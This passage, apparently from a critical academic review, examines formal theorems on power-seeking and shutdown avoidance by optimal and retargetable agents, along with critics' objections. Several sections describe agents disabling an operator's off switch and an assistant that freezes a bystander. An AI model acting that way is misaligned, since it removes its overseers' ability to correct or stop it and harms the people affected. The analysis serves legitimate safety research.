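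A defender could also question the remedy because Dreamland, though inescapable for the agent, would really run on a computer that people could turn off. An agent that wanted to count sheep for ever would have reason to protect the power supply before going in. To include this, a modeller would have to add an arrow from Dreamland to shutdown and states in which the agent has protected the computer. Counting states would then favour whichever part of the new diagram the modeller had divided most finely.

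Tarsney defends a version of instrumental convergence against this kind of scepticism without relying on the theorems, which he says make "substantial assumptions" about the agent's decision situations. He holds that in many situations no useful notion of power ranks the agent's options. The choice between Dreamland and a room may be such a situation, since Dreamland offers more states to move between but no influence on anything outside it.

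### When chance breaks the match

Even with agreed states, the theorems need an exact match between the options. Swapping states only reorders the numbers in a list of visits, so a long-run list with a single 1 can't become one with two entries of 1/2.

Suppose the agent in the candy environment gets one of the ten flavours at random instead of choosing. Taking the candy is then a single option, and its long-run list has ten entries of 1/10. It matches neither the chocolate nor the hug, so the theorems don't apply. With uniform rewards, the agent still tends to wait. The average of the ten candy values has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/120, so the chance that the chocolate and the hug both fall below it is

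1/4 + 1/120 = 31/120 ≈ 26%

and the agent waits in the other 74% of cases. But now take a reward function that gives 1 to one final state and 0 to everything else. If the 1 is on any of the flavours, the random candy is worth 1/10 and waiting is worth nothing. That happens in ten of the twelve positions it can occupy among the final states, so most variants in this orbit favour the candy. If the theorems applied, no orbit could have such a majority.

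After people switch a machine off, what happens next depends on them and on chance. So if the states describe the world and not just the machine, shutdown is more like the random candy than a single circle.

The same difficulty affects Pac-Man. In a version that ofer proposed, at least one ghost is always moving at random. Running into a nearby ghost is still certain to lead to one particular final screen, but an agent that survives can't be certain of reaching any particular screen later, because every screen shows where the ghosts are. So no option that involves surviving matches immediate death. Corollary 6.14 doesn't apply either, because it needs a second state in which the agent can be sure of staying forever. Survival may well be optimal for most reward functions in this game too, but showing that would take a different argument.

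The definitions in the final version of the paper allow chance, so ofer's claim that the theorems generally don't apply to environments with chance is somewhat too broad. Two rooms with identical slot machines, for example, match each other. But the probabilities have to be the same, so a coin that lands heads 51% of the time doesn't match a fair one. Turner and colleagues concede that "irregular stochasticity" can make the condition hard to satisfy, and they ask for future work on sets of outcomes that are almost similar.

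### Loops and actions the agent can undo

Two other items on ofer's list concern cycles, which are routes that return the agent to a state it has already visited. A cycle doesn't always prevent a match. In the paper's main example, the agent can alternate between two states in the left room and do the same in the right room. But ofer pointed out that the match fails if the smaller side has a cycle of a length that the larger side lacks.

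Suppose one road leads to a one-way loop of three states and another leads to a hundred separate places where the agent can stop. The loop's long-run list has three entries of 1/3, and no list on the other road matches it, so the symmetry fails. A far-sighted agent still tends to take the road with the stopping places. The loop's long-run reward is the average of its three values, so it can be strictly best only if it contains the highest of all 103 values. When the values differ, the loop is therefore best in at most 3 out of 103 variants. This means the symmetry is sufficient to prove the tendency but not necessary for it to exist.

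According to ofer, the theorems don't apply in any state where the agent can take a reversible action. The paper's final version is less restrictive. The part of Proposition 6.9 about POWER rules out a return only after the action with fewer options, so the agent may be able to come back after the other one. The objection is stronger for a far-sighted agent. An action it can undo leaves all its long-run options available, including those it could have reached by the alternative. The two actions then don't lead to separate sets of outcomes, so the paper's argument about forks in the road doesn't cover them. Much of a robot's movement around a room is reversible in this sense.

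One of ofer's examples, a car on a one-way street, shows what can happen when outcomes overlap. The street has five states in a row, the last of which represents shutdown, and the car can stop in any state or drive on to the next. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, POWER is 5/6 in the first state and 4/5 in the second, so the car keeps the most POWER by staying where it is. But the first state has the highest reward in only one variant out of five, and in the other four the car drives on. Turner replied that Theorem 6.13 still correctly predicts where the car ends up, since it stops before the last state in four variants out of five. A reader who took the theorem to mean that the car tends to avoid the next state would get the first move wrong.

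### The vase

The most instructive dispute was about whether the robot's optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase. The version of the paper that ofer criticised suggested that they do, without saying when. In reply, ofer proposed swapping the value of each state in which the vase is intact with the value of the same state with the vase broken. This turns every reward function that favours keeping the vase into one that favours breaking it, and vice versa, so neither kind can be in the majority.

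Turner answered that he meant only the immediate choice, as the final version makes clear. A small example shows how both can be right. A robot carries a vase through a hall and then stays in a kitchen forever. It can break the vase on entering the hall, break it on entering the kitchen, or leave it intact. Each room has two states, one with the vase intact and one with it broken, and a broken vase stays broken.

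With uniform rewards and γ very close to 1, the robot breaks the vase in the hall only if it prefers a broken vase in both places. If it prefers an intact vase in the kitchen, it has to leave the vase intact in the hall. If it prefers a broken vase only in the kitchen, it waits. So it breaks the vase at the first opportunity about a quarter of the time, which supports Turner's claim. But when it stops in the kitchen, the vase is broken half the time, as ofer's swap implies. A tendency to keep an option open for one more step is therefore much weaker than a tendency to preserve the thing that provides the option.

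### Similar rooms and independent factors

Turner and colleagues argue that their theorem for far-sighted agents applies to many of the environments researchers use, because these tend to be spatially regular and to divide into independent factors. A factor is a feature, such as the room number or the robot's position in the room, that can change while the others stay the same. If a robot can move reliably around three similar rooms, changing the room number turns every long-run outcome in one room into an outcome in another. If the left door leads to one of the rooms and the right door to the other two, the right side contains two separate copies of the left. Going right is then optimal in at least two thirds of the untied variants, by the stronger bound that Turner and Tadepalli proved.

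Independent factors often leave this ratio unchanged, for the same reason that the lamp made no difference to the candy. Shutdown is different, because a robot that is switched off can't work a lamp. If the robot can set twenty lamps while it is running, each place where it can stop becomes 2²⁰, or about a million, outcomes, while immediate shutdown remains a single option. This supports Turner and colleagues' guess that more complex environments create stronger incentives to seek power. The argument relies only on a machine having to be running to do anything, not on any likeness between robots and people. But the extra outcomes count only if the robot's goals can depend on the lamps and the lamps stay as the robot left them. If people reset them at random, the outcomes become lotteries and the match may fail.

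When ofer asked what showed that most relevant environments have the right symmetries, Turner pointed to Pac-Man, noughts and crosses, the robot with the vase, and SafeLife, a game-like environment for testing whether agents cause side effects. He thought these examples were enough to support a speculation. All four are artificial worlds, which programmers commonly build from repeated squares and uniform rules. Extending the result to an office or a power station is an argument by analogy, with games rather than people as the familiar system.

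The laws of physics are the same in every room, which gives some independent reason to expect regularity in the real world. But real rooms contain different objects and people, and few events in them have exactly equal probabilities. Exact matches are probably rare, and a theorem about approximate matches would need some measure of how close a match has to be. Engineers could then compare that measure with how a real system works.

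### Shutdown as a permanent state

Modelling shutdown as a terminal state is common, but it needs a reason. A machine can't choose anything while it is off, which is clear without comparing it to people. That doesn't mean it will stay off, since an operator can often restart a program from a saved copy, whereas people don't come back from death.

If the operators always restart the machine after a fixed delay, with its goals and surroundings unchanged, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward loses nothing by being switched off, because a finite pause doesn't affect that average. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a ten-step pause makes later rewards worth about 10% less, though the agent's incentive also depends on what reward, if any, it receives during the pause. If the operators delete the program or train it to pursue something else, a terminal state may be a fair description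 with respect to the old goal. For an existing system, we can ask the operators what they do. For a future system, a modeller who treats shutdown as permanent only because it seems like dying has moved the analogy into a modelling choice.

The same question arises about what a trained system has learned. *The Veto Variable* (2026) claims proof and measurement only for optimal policies, goals that fit an agent's training, and small simulated grid worlds. It leaves open whether the most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable. An experimenter could also test whether a system treats different kinds of shutdown alike, for example by offering it a short pause in one trial and permanent deletion in another. If the system accepts the pause but resists deletion, it is wrong to model shutdown as a single state for that system.

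## Optimality, and what remains when it is dropped

Even if we agree on the states and know the reward function, the 2021 theorems describe only optimal policies, which no other policy can beat. A real system makes mistakes and overlooks possibilities, so we can apply the theorems to it only if those failings don't change the result.

Turner and colleagues call optimal policies "a reasonable formalization" of highly intelligent agents. They admit that learned policies are rarely optimal, but point out that reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, aims to bring policies closer to the optimum. Optimality also keeps the mathematics simple. The environment, the reward function and the discount rate determine which policies are optimal, so there is no need to describe how the agent thinks, whereas modelling an imperfect agent requires specifying its mistakes.

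### What optimality grants

An optimal policy is the best rule for the environment as it really is, including parts the agent has never seen. An agent that follows one behaves as if it knew where every action leads and had unlimited time to compare plans. Turner and colleagues use a lottery to illustrate the problem. Under some policy you buy the winning ticket, so a measure based on optimal policies implies that you have the power to win, which you obviously lack.

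Their appendix gives a more exact example. The agent always has 10^(10^10) actions, which is a one followed by ten billion zeros. From the starting state, half of these lead to a state on the left and half to a state on the right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth.

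With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the right-hand state has POWER 3/4, because the agent can reach three final states from it, and the left-hand state has POWER 2/3. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two special actions. For this agent, the right-hand state leads to only one final state, worth 1/2 on average, so it does better on average from the left-hand state.

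Turner and colleagues define **suboptimal POWER** to describe such agents. It replaces the best possible value with the value the agent would get from the policy it would actually follow for each reward function. In the starting state, suboptimal POWER is 1/2 when the agent acts at random, 3/4 when it can reach three of the final states, and 5/6 when it can reach all five.

The agent's behaviour changes too. Optimal policies go right for three fifths of reward functions, because three of the five final states are there. The agent that knows only three final states goes left for two thirds of reward functions. Not knowing about some final states can therefore reverse the direction the agent takes for most reward functions, and optimality is a harmless idealisation only if someone has checked what the agent can find.

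In an online discussion, Turner answered a critic by comparing his theory to the physicists' joke about modelling a cow as a sphere. He said that someone who starts with a spherical cow and then asks which differences from real cows matter is better off than someone who refuses to think about spherical cows at all. The critic replied that a model based on optimal policies is more like a spherical cow of infinite weight. Such a model, the critic said, seems to predict that the cow will roll downhill, but really predicts that it will tear a hole in spacetime and swallow the bottom of the hill.

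Turner replied with an example of reasoning that does deserve this criticism. Suppose the laws of physics turn an agent into a god if it performs some convoluted series of actions. Becoming a god immediately is then optimal for the vast majority of agents, but that is no reason to expect a real agent to do it, since even a very intelligent agent may never discover the right actions.

He thought the argument about shutdown was better. For most goals, people can think of a plan that serves the goal better than being shut down, so a more capable system should be able to think of one as well. This argument doesn't assume optimality, but it does compare the machine with people, in ability though not in motives. Researchers can test the comparison by giving a system tasks that require such plans. Even if the system passes, it may not act on every plan it can find.

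### Procedures with a setting

Turner and Tadepalli drop optimality altogether. They consider any procedure whose choice among outcomes depends on a setting, called its **parameter**. The parameter might be a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, or the reward function that engineers use in training. As before, permuting a parameter gives its variants, which together form an orbit.

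Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let f(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure picks an outcome from A when its parameter is θ. The procedure is **simply retargetable** from A to B if there is a single permutation φ such that

if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φθ) < f(B | φθ)

for every θ. In other words, the same swap turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. In each orbit, at least as many variants then favour B as favour A, by the swap argument from the 2021 paper. The argument no longer requires the agent to maximise anything.

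In the Pac-Man example, A contains only death by the ghost, and B contains the cherry and the apple. The table shows the probability that Pac-Man survives under four procedures, for each way of assigning the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. The maximiser picks the outcome with the highest value, and the minimiser picks the one with the lowest. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3. The Boltzmann chooser picks each outcome with probability proportional to e^(value/T), where the temperature T is 1.

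| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Satisficer | Boltzmann chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.000 |

The maximiser and the minimiser each survive in four of the six rows, although they want opposite things. The Boltzmann chooser also favours survival in four rows. The satisficer strictly favours survival in only two and is indifferent in the other four. (Turner and Tadepalli's caption gives two thirds for all four procedures, which is wrong for the satisficer, but their theorem still holds, because no row favours the ghost.)

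Choosing less carefully can increase the number of variants that favour survival. At temperatures above about 10.4, the Boltzmann chooser is more likely to survive than to die in all six rows, even when the ghost has the highest value, because it chooses almost at random and two of the three outcomes involve survival.

### The counting proof

Simple retargetability guarantees only an even split or better. For a stronger result, Turner and Tadepalli define a procedure as **n-retargetable** from A to B if there are n permutations that each turn any A-favouring variant in an orbit into a B-favouring one. The new variants must be valid settings for the procedure, and no two permutations may produce the same variant, even from different starting variants.

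Theorem 3.6 states that at least n times as many variants in every orbit then favour B as favour A. To prove it, suppose that k variants in an orbit favour A. Each permutation turns these into k different variants that favour B, because a permutation never maps two different variants to the same one. The n groups of k don't overlap, so at least nk variants favour B.

The maximiser chooses the ghost in the first two rows of the table. Swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's turns these into the third and fifth rows, and swapping it with the apple's turns them into the sixth and fourth. The four new rows are all different, so n is 2 and the ratio is at least two to one.

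An example in the paper's appendix shows why the groups must not overlap. The possible values are 1, 2 and 3, and a machine chooses the ghost when the ghost, cherry and apple have the values (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) or (3, 2, 1), and a fruit otherwise. Swapping the ghost's value with either fruit's turns each ghost variant into a fruit variant. But both swaps produce the same three fruit variants, so the machine chooses the ghost in three variants and a fruit in the other three.

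### What qualifies as retargetable

Turner and Tadepalli prove that the result covers every procedure that chooses using only the expected utilities of its options, provided that B contains n copies of A and the swaps leave the whole set of options unchanged. Such a procedure distinguishes a ghost from a cherry only by their utilities. The result covers even a machine that picks the outcome with utility closest to 7. This machine chooses whichever outcome is worth 5, so it survives in four of the six rows.

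The condition about copies comes from the 2021 paper, so the environment still has to have the right symmetry, however the agent chooses.

The result also covers some cautious designs. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser as a safer alternative to a maximiser. It picks at random from, say, the best tenth of its options. Turner and Tadepalli's proof applies to quantilisers that start by treating all options as equally likely. If a quantiliser instead started by weighting options by how often people choose them, unusual ways of gaining power could have very little weight, and the proof wouldn't cover it.

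The condition doesn't require anything that resembles an agent. One of Turner and Tadepalli's procedures has a parameter from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man to the ghost only if the parameter is 1. Swapping 1 with each of the other numbers gives five permutations, so five settings lead to survival for every one that leads to death, the same ratio as for a die with "ghost" written on one face.

A procedure that ignores its parameter and picks one of the three outcomes at random also qualifies. It avoids the ghost two thirds of the time under every setting, so no setting favours the ghost and a swap has nothing to reverse. A procedure that always chooses the ghost doesn't qualify, because no swap changes its choice, but one that always chooses the cherry does, although nobody could redirect it either. So "retargetable" is a misleading name for the formal condition, which a procedure can also meet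 by favouring B from the start.

Some realistic systems fall outside the result. A program that only copies recorded human behaviour, for example, has no utility function to permute.

### Random outcomes and random actions

The random procedure picks an outcome at random and then carries out a plan to reach it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random. Suppose Pac-Man needs ten correct moves in a row to reach either fruit, with two possible moves each time. If he moves at random, he gets there about once in a thousand attempts. If he instead uses the random procedure to pick among the three outcomes, he survives two times out of three.

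The theorem removes the assumption that the agent chooses well, but using it to predict survival still requires an agent that can carry out its choice. Such an agent needs much of the knowledge that an optimal agent is assumed to have. For example, the agent with 10^(10^10) possible actions can't choose a final state that it will never learn to reach.

### Montezuma's Revenge

To see how this might work with learning systems, Turner and Tadepalli analyse Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure and avoids traps. The game is hard for learning programs because rewards are rare. The player starts on a platform and has five actions (up, down, left, right and jump). Going down leads to a ladder.

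They begin with the opening move. If each action has its own reward and the agent takes the action with the highest, something other than "down" wins in at least four fifths of the variants that don't tie. A simple learning program gives the same ratio. It tries opening moves for 100 rounds, usually repeating the best one so far and occasionally exploring. If it explores with probability ε, it finds the best action with a probability of at least

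1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰

which is about 92% when ε is one tenth.

Now suppose the agent will die unless it goes down. If the parameter assigns rewards to opening moves, most variants lead the agent to choose another move and die. If the parameter assigns rewards to later outcomes, most variants lead it to go down and live. The theorem is correct in both cases, so the prediction depends on what the modeller permutes. Turner and Tadepalli consider systems less worrying, but also less useful, if they can be retargeted only over actions and not over outcomes.

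They then consider whether the agent leaves the first room within 1,000 steps. If the reward can assign a separate value to each possible final screen, leaving is better for most variants, because the agent can produce far more screens by leaving, though they don't count them. They also consider a simpler reward, which adds up fixed values for the keys, swords, torches and amulets the agent holds at the end. For this reward, they prove that the variants that favour leaving outnumber those that favour staying by at least three to one, because the agent can get only a key in the first room but can get a sword, a torch or an amulet outside it.

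This proof includes rewards that penalise every item. The best result is then an empty inventory, which the player can have without leaving the room. Turner and Tadepalli's agent picks at random among the best final screens, and the player can reach most screens that show an empty inventory only by leaving the room. So the agent usually leaves, although it has no use for anything outside.

The paper's argument for real learning algorithms is less formal. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, scored zero in published tests on this game, so it never picked up the first key. Changing the values of the items can't affect what it learns, because it never collects an item. It stays in the room whatever the items are worth, like the procedure that always chooses the ghost.

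Turner and Tadepalli then imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, where there is a sword. They assume that every item has a positive value, that no two values are equal, and that the agent will fetch the sword if it is worth more than the key. If the agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more, so swapping the two values makes the agent leave. (Holding both items would be even better, so an optimal agent would leave in either case. The argument also covers an agent that misses this.)

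The assumption about values excludes the case in which every item is worth nothing, because permuting zeros changes nothing and an agent trained without any reward would tend to stay where it started. Turner and Tadepalli also infer the retargetability of Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed to explore thoroughly. They argue that it is "probably" good at exploring with this kind of reward and is therefore more retargetable than DQN, but they didn't train either algorithm on permuted rewards.

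### What "seek" adds

For the dispute about anthropomorphism, this result is stronger than the 2021 theorems. A die or a random choice of fruit has no human motives, so the mathematics doesn't depend on attributing such motives to machines. It also doesn't depend on assuming a fixed goal and perfect calculation, a combination Mitchell thought might be incoherent.

But the conclusion is correspondingly weak, because a tendency that random choice can produce isn't evidence that the agent wants power or tries to get it. The theorem shows that for most settings, procedures of this kind reach the larger set of outcomes at least as often as the smaller one. Turner and Tadepalli define a policy as seeking power if its actions lead to states from which an agent can do well under many reward functions. By this definition, Pac-Man seeks power even if he picked the apple at random. McDermott would suggest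 replacing "seeking power" with a neutral label such as G0034, which doesn't imply a motive.

In ordinary use, someone who seeks power gives up other things to get it and looks for another route when the usual one is blocked. The random chooser does neither to survive. If a programmer gave the game ten endings in which the ghost catches Pac-Man, alongside the two fruit endings, the random chooser would die ten times out of twelve and do nothing to improve its odds. To show that a system seeks power in the ordinary sense, an experimenter could put obstacles in its way, or make it give something up to stay in control, and see what it does.

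Thorstad makes a related distinction by dividing Bostrom's thesis into two claims. Goal Realization holds that certain means would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit holds that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people and the law.

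He notes that arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit often assume that AI systems optimise goals, which may not be true. The 2022 theorem doesn't need that assumption to support a claim about how often procedures reach certain outcomes. But it doesn't supply the missing step to Goal Pursuit, which is a claim about what agents try to do.

### Whether useful systems are more retargetable

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning algorithms will become more retargetable as they improve. People want algorithms that can learn many tasks, and an algorithm that behaves differently when its reward changes seems to fit that description. If an agent is rewarded only for being in the starting position of Montezuma's Revenge, any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay there. If the reward moves to the end of the game, only a strong algorithm will learn to win. Similarly, they say the agents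 of 2022 were harmless because they couldn't learn the complex behaviour needed to resist their designers.

This is plausible as a claim about ability, because an algorithm that never discovers an outcome can't learn to pursue it, and better exploration removes that limit. But a useful system only has to be retargetable among the jobs people want done, while the argument about shutdown requires it to be retargetable from accepting shutdown to avoiding it. A taxi can take passengers to any address and still stop at every red light. A system that did any job it was given but always accepted shutdown would be very useful, and no permutation of its tasks would make it resist. The theorem doesn't show whether engineers can build such a system.

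A highly retargetable system is also easier to direct towards what its designers want. The danger depends on how often they choose a bad setting, and counting every setting equally doesn't show how often that happens. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results may not be worrying if an AI shares human interests or isn't retargetable. Researchers could measure retargetability by training the same algorithm on a reward function and on permuted versions of it, and comparing what the trained systems do.

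Turner and Tadepalli also suggest, in what they clearly label as speculation, that a very capable agent may pursue goals it represents internally, and that different rewards would produce different goals. They warn in a footnote that training on a reward needn't make an agent pursue that reward. They support the second suggestion with an analogy to people, saying that "changing a person's reward circuitry" would presumably change that person's priorities. The theorem had made the comparison with people unnecessary, but the comparison returns when the argument moves from the outcomes a procedure reaches to the goals an agent has.

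## From keeping options open to power over people

An agent can seek POWER without taking anything from anyone. Suppose a model's only states are five television channels, and the viewer can reach any channel in one step and stay there. With uniform rewards, her POWER is 5/6 at every discount rate, and Turner and colleagues prove that no agent in an environment with those five states can have more. But she controls only a television, while people who fear power-seeking machines are thinking of control over other people.

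### Money and restraint

Turner and colleagues adopt what philosophers call the dispositional view of power, citing a 2019 book by Faridun Sattarov. On this view, power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The best total reward an agent can get measures how well it can achieve one goal, so they measure power by averaging that total over many goals. They note that people say "money is power", and that money is useful for many goals. They also note that a physically restrained person has little power, because being tied up makes most goals harder to pursue.

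Political theorists also treat power as a capacity, but they distinguish between kinds of power. The textbook chapter *Power* separates "power to" from "power over" and holds that an agent's power typically depends on its relations to other agents. POWER measures only "power to". For example, a castaway with tools and a boat may have plenty of "power to" but no power over anyone.

The everyday examples of money and being tied up both blur the difference between having options and having power over people. Money works mainly by getting other people to provide goods or do work, so it buys nothing on an empty island. A person who is tied up has usually been overpowered by someone else. The formula counts only the lost options, so a person pinned under a fallen tree has as little POWER as a tied-up prisoner.

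The verdict on the prisoner also depends on which goals we count. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only possible goal is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. Similarly, a hermit who wants only to stay in his cell loses nothing when someone locks the door. We reach the usual verdict again if we count every rearrangement of that goal equally. Counting goals equally therefore affects which states we call powerful, as well as what we expect agents to do.

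Temporary losses hardly matter to a patient agent. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent can move between two states in one step each way, the POWER of those states differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, a robot that steps aside to let someone pass loses at most 0.01 POWER. It has much more reason to resist a loss it can't reverse.

### POWER and empowerment

Empowerment, the older measure from information theory, is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and the state n steps later. Roughly, it measures how much the agent's actions could affect that later state. It requires no list of goals, so it avoids the hermit problem.

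Empowerment can fail to measure control over a sequence of events. Suppose an agent chooses one of two lunches and then settles permanently on one of two dinners. In one version of the environment, each lunch leads to a fixed dinner, and in the other, the agent chooses dinner separately. Two states are reachable at each step in both versions, so empowerment is the same for every n. But with uniform rewards and γ = 1/2, POWER is 37/60 when lunch fixes dinner and 40/60 when the agent chooses them separately, because a separate choice lets it have both its favourite lunch and its favourite dinner. At γ = 1 the difference disappears, since only the dinner counts.

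Turner and colleagues use a similar pair of environments to argue for POWER. They accept that measuring the effect of actions on whole sequences of states could repair empowerment. For an agent that plans ahead and whose reward depends on the states along the way, POWER is a better measure than empowerment as currently defined.

Researchers can calculate either quantity for a person as well as for a machine. In work that Turner and colleagues cite, game-playing agents that minimised a human's empowerment became adversaries, and agents that maximised it became helpful. Because those agents had the human's empowerment as their objective, the experiments don't show whether an agent that increases its own power reduces anyone else's.

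### Adding an operator

In a single-agent MDP, people are part of the environment. The transition probabilities can account for a person pressing a switch, but that person has no reward function, so nothing in the model counts as a loss to them.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They only conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in ...", and they write that they don't yet formally understand "if, when, or why" policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others. This caution is easily lost when others describe the work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) presents it as a formal statement of the instrumental convergence thesis and lists convincing other agents to do what the AI wants as an example of a useful subgoal, although the theorems include no other agents.

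A small model shows what has to be added. A robot ends up in one of three states: permanently switched off, making tea, or making coffee. The robot and its operator each have their own values for these states, all random numbers between 0 and 1. The operator acts first and may switch the robot off. If she doesn't, the robot picks the state it values most.

If the robot's values are independent of hers, leaving it alone is like drawing one of the three states at random. She therefore switches it off when "off" is worth more to her than the average of the three, which happens half the time. In the far-sighted case, her POWER is 43/72, or about 0.60, and the robot's is 5/8. If the robot disables the switch beforehand, its POWER rises to 3/4 and hers falls to 1/2. Disabling the switch is strictly better for the robot under two thirds of its reward functions and is never worse.

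If the robot and the operator share values and she knows it, she has no reason to use the switch, because the robot will choose what she likes best. Both have POWER 3/4 with or without the switch, so she loses nothing if it is disabled.

The robot has the same three final states in both cases, so a theorem about its options gives the same result for both. Whether the operator loses depends on how the robot's goals relate to hers. Even when she loses, her loss of 7/72 is smaller than the robot's gain of 9/72.

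### POWER in games

Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extends the definition to several agents, in a project that Turner supervised. The setting is a Bayesian game. Each player has a private type, which determines what that player wants, and all the players act at the same time. Once we fix everyone's strategy, a player's POWER is

the average, over the player's types, of the best expected reward the player could get by changing only their own action

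Stavrianos illustrates this with a team project. Your POWER is greatest if your teammates do whatever you ask, and smallest if they sabotage it. Your POWER is usually somewhere in between, because your teammates have goals of their own.

The main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number. The players' POWER then adds up to at least that number, and equals it only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

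Matching pennies is a simple example. Two players each show a coin, and one wins a prize of 1 if the coins match, while the other wins it if they differ. If both always show heads, each has POWER 1, because one is already winning and the other could win by switching to tails. Their POWER totals 2, although there is only one prize. If both choose at random, each has POWER 1/2 and the total is 1. The proof uses the same comparison. A player's best reply earns at least the player's actual payoff, and the actual payoffs add up to the constant.

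Stavrianos uses "power-scarcity" for the general idea that as agents get better at taking their opportunities, POWER becomes scarcer and one agent's gain tends to be another's loss. A commenter called the result fairly obvious, since playing better in such a game leaves opponents fewer opportunities. Turner replied that he had found it surprising, because he had expected total POWER to be constant however badly people played.

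Assuming a constant-sum game is a problem for the argument about AI, because one side's reward is then the other side's loss by definition, and conflict is present before anybody seeks power. Oddly, the definition also makes a player's POWER depend only on how the others play, so playing better lowers the opponents' POWER without raising one's own. This means nobody can seek POWER by playing well in a single round. Stavrianos planned a version with many rounds to deal with this.

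At the other extreme, where all players have identical rewards, bad coordination can still leave them with less POWER than they could have. This contradicts Stavrianos's suspicion that everyone has the maximum in this case. Suppose two friends both get 2 from meeting at a café, 1 from meeting at a bar and nothing if they miss each other. If each expects the other at the bar, going there is an equilibrium, and each has POWER 1 instead of 2.

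### An assistant and a bystander

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured losses of this kind in simulations. A user, a bystander and an AI assistant share a five-by-five grid with boxes that can block the way. The user and the bystander walk towards their own goals. The researchers trained the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it, and neither objective includes the bystander. They counted a layout as disempowering if the bystander had less empowerment than under an assistant that acts at random. The table gives the share of disempowering layouts, out of 100 for each row.

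| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two assistants in each row faced the same layouts, so the differences between the columns come from the objective. These differences are largest in the last row. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistant's training signal already assumes a bystander who moves at random, so it gains little from freezing the bystander. The left-hand column also shows that giving an assistant more abilities doesn't always make things worse.

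In some of these cases the assistant did very little. One bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learned to leave the box in place because moving it would never help the user. An assistant that moved boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander.

The experiment used simulated people in tiny rooms who never adapt to what the assistant does, so its percentages don't measure what would happen in offices or hospitals. But it is evidence against inferring a tendency to disempower people from the structure of the environment, which is how the power-seeking theorems derive a tendency to seek power. The assistant sought no power for itself, yet one person lost influence because it was increasing another person's. When the researchers rewarded the assistant for the empowerment of both people, bystanders gained empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where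 they had previously lost it, and the user got less reward.

### How much power, and for what

A machine that disables one switch has taken some control from one operator. The argument for catastrophe requires far more, so Thorstad distinguishes Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit from a stronger claim, **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit**, which holds that many intelligent agents would probably pursue power so far that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

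Thorstad notes that he hopes to receive his salary every month, but that hardly anyone seeks to rule the world. These are human examples, but he needs them only to show that the weaker claims don't imply the strongest one, and a single counterexample is enough for that. His remark that most people find world domination unappealing is not evidence about machines.

He then accuses Turner and colleagues of shifting the premise. In his view, their results naturally support a claim he calls Shutdown Avoidance, that an agent pursuing goals that would disempower humanity will probably resist being switched off. This is a useful reply to someone who says we could always switch the machine off. But it assumes that machines will have such goals, which is what the dispute is about.

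The charge is right about catastrophe but slightly understates what the theorems show. They cover most reward functions, including harmless ones, so they don't assume that the agent has a dangerous goal. In the model with the operator, a robot that only wants to make tea still has reason to disable the switch. If people hold the switch and the robot can reach it, avoiding shutdown is already a way of gaining power over someone. To extend this to humanity as a whole, we would have to assume that the robot can't keep itself running without controlling everyone who might interfere. Thorstad accepts that the argument would work if agents saw full disempowerment as necessary for preventing shutdown. But a robot might avoid shutdown without disempowering anyone, by being so useful that nobody wants to turn it off.

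Thorstad considers two ways to argue from keeping options open to seeking power over people. The first is that keeping options open requires as many resources as possible. He answers, following Gallow, that disempowering people may itself close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. An agent can also prefer to keep its options open without being determined to make them as secure as possible. The second is that agents seek POWER, and that this is already the problem. But POWER is only a good position from which to pursue one's goals, and an agent could want it in order to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

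Gaining power can also be a detour, as it was for the agent choosing between north and north-east. Turner's 2019 post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* illustrates the same layout with a student who could keep an extra career open by attending trade school first, but who for most goals does better to go straight to college. Turner concedes that the example "kills any hope" of a theorem that agents always head for the states with the most power. Taking over the world may be a detour too, since an agent that can already do its job would lose time by conquering everybody first, unless conquest made the job go much better.

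### Power as a set of lotteries

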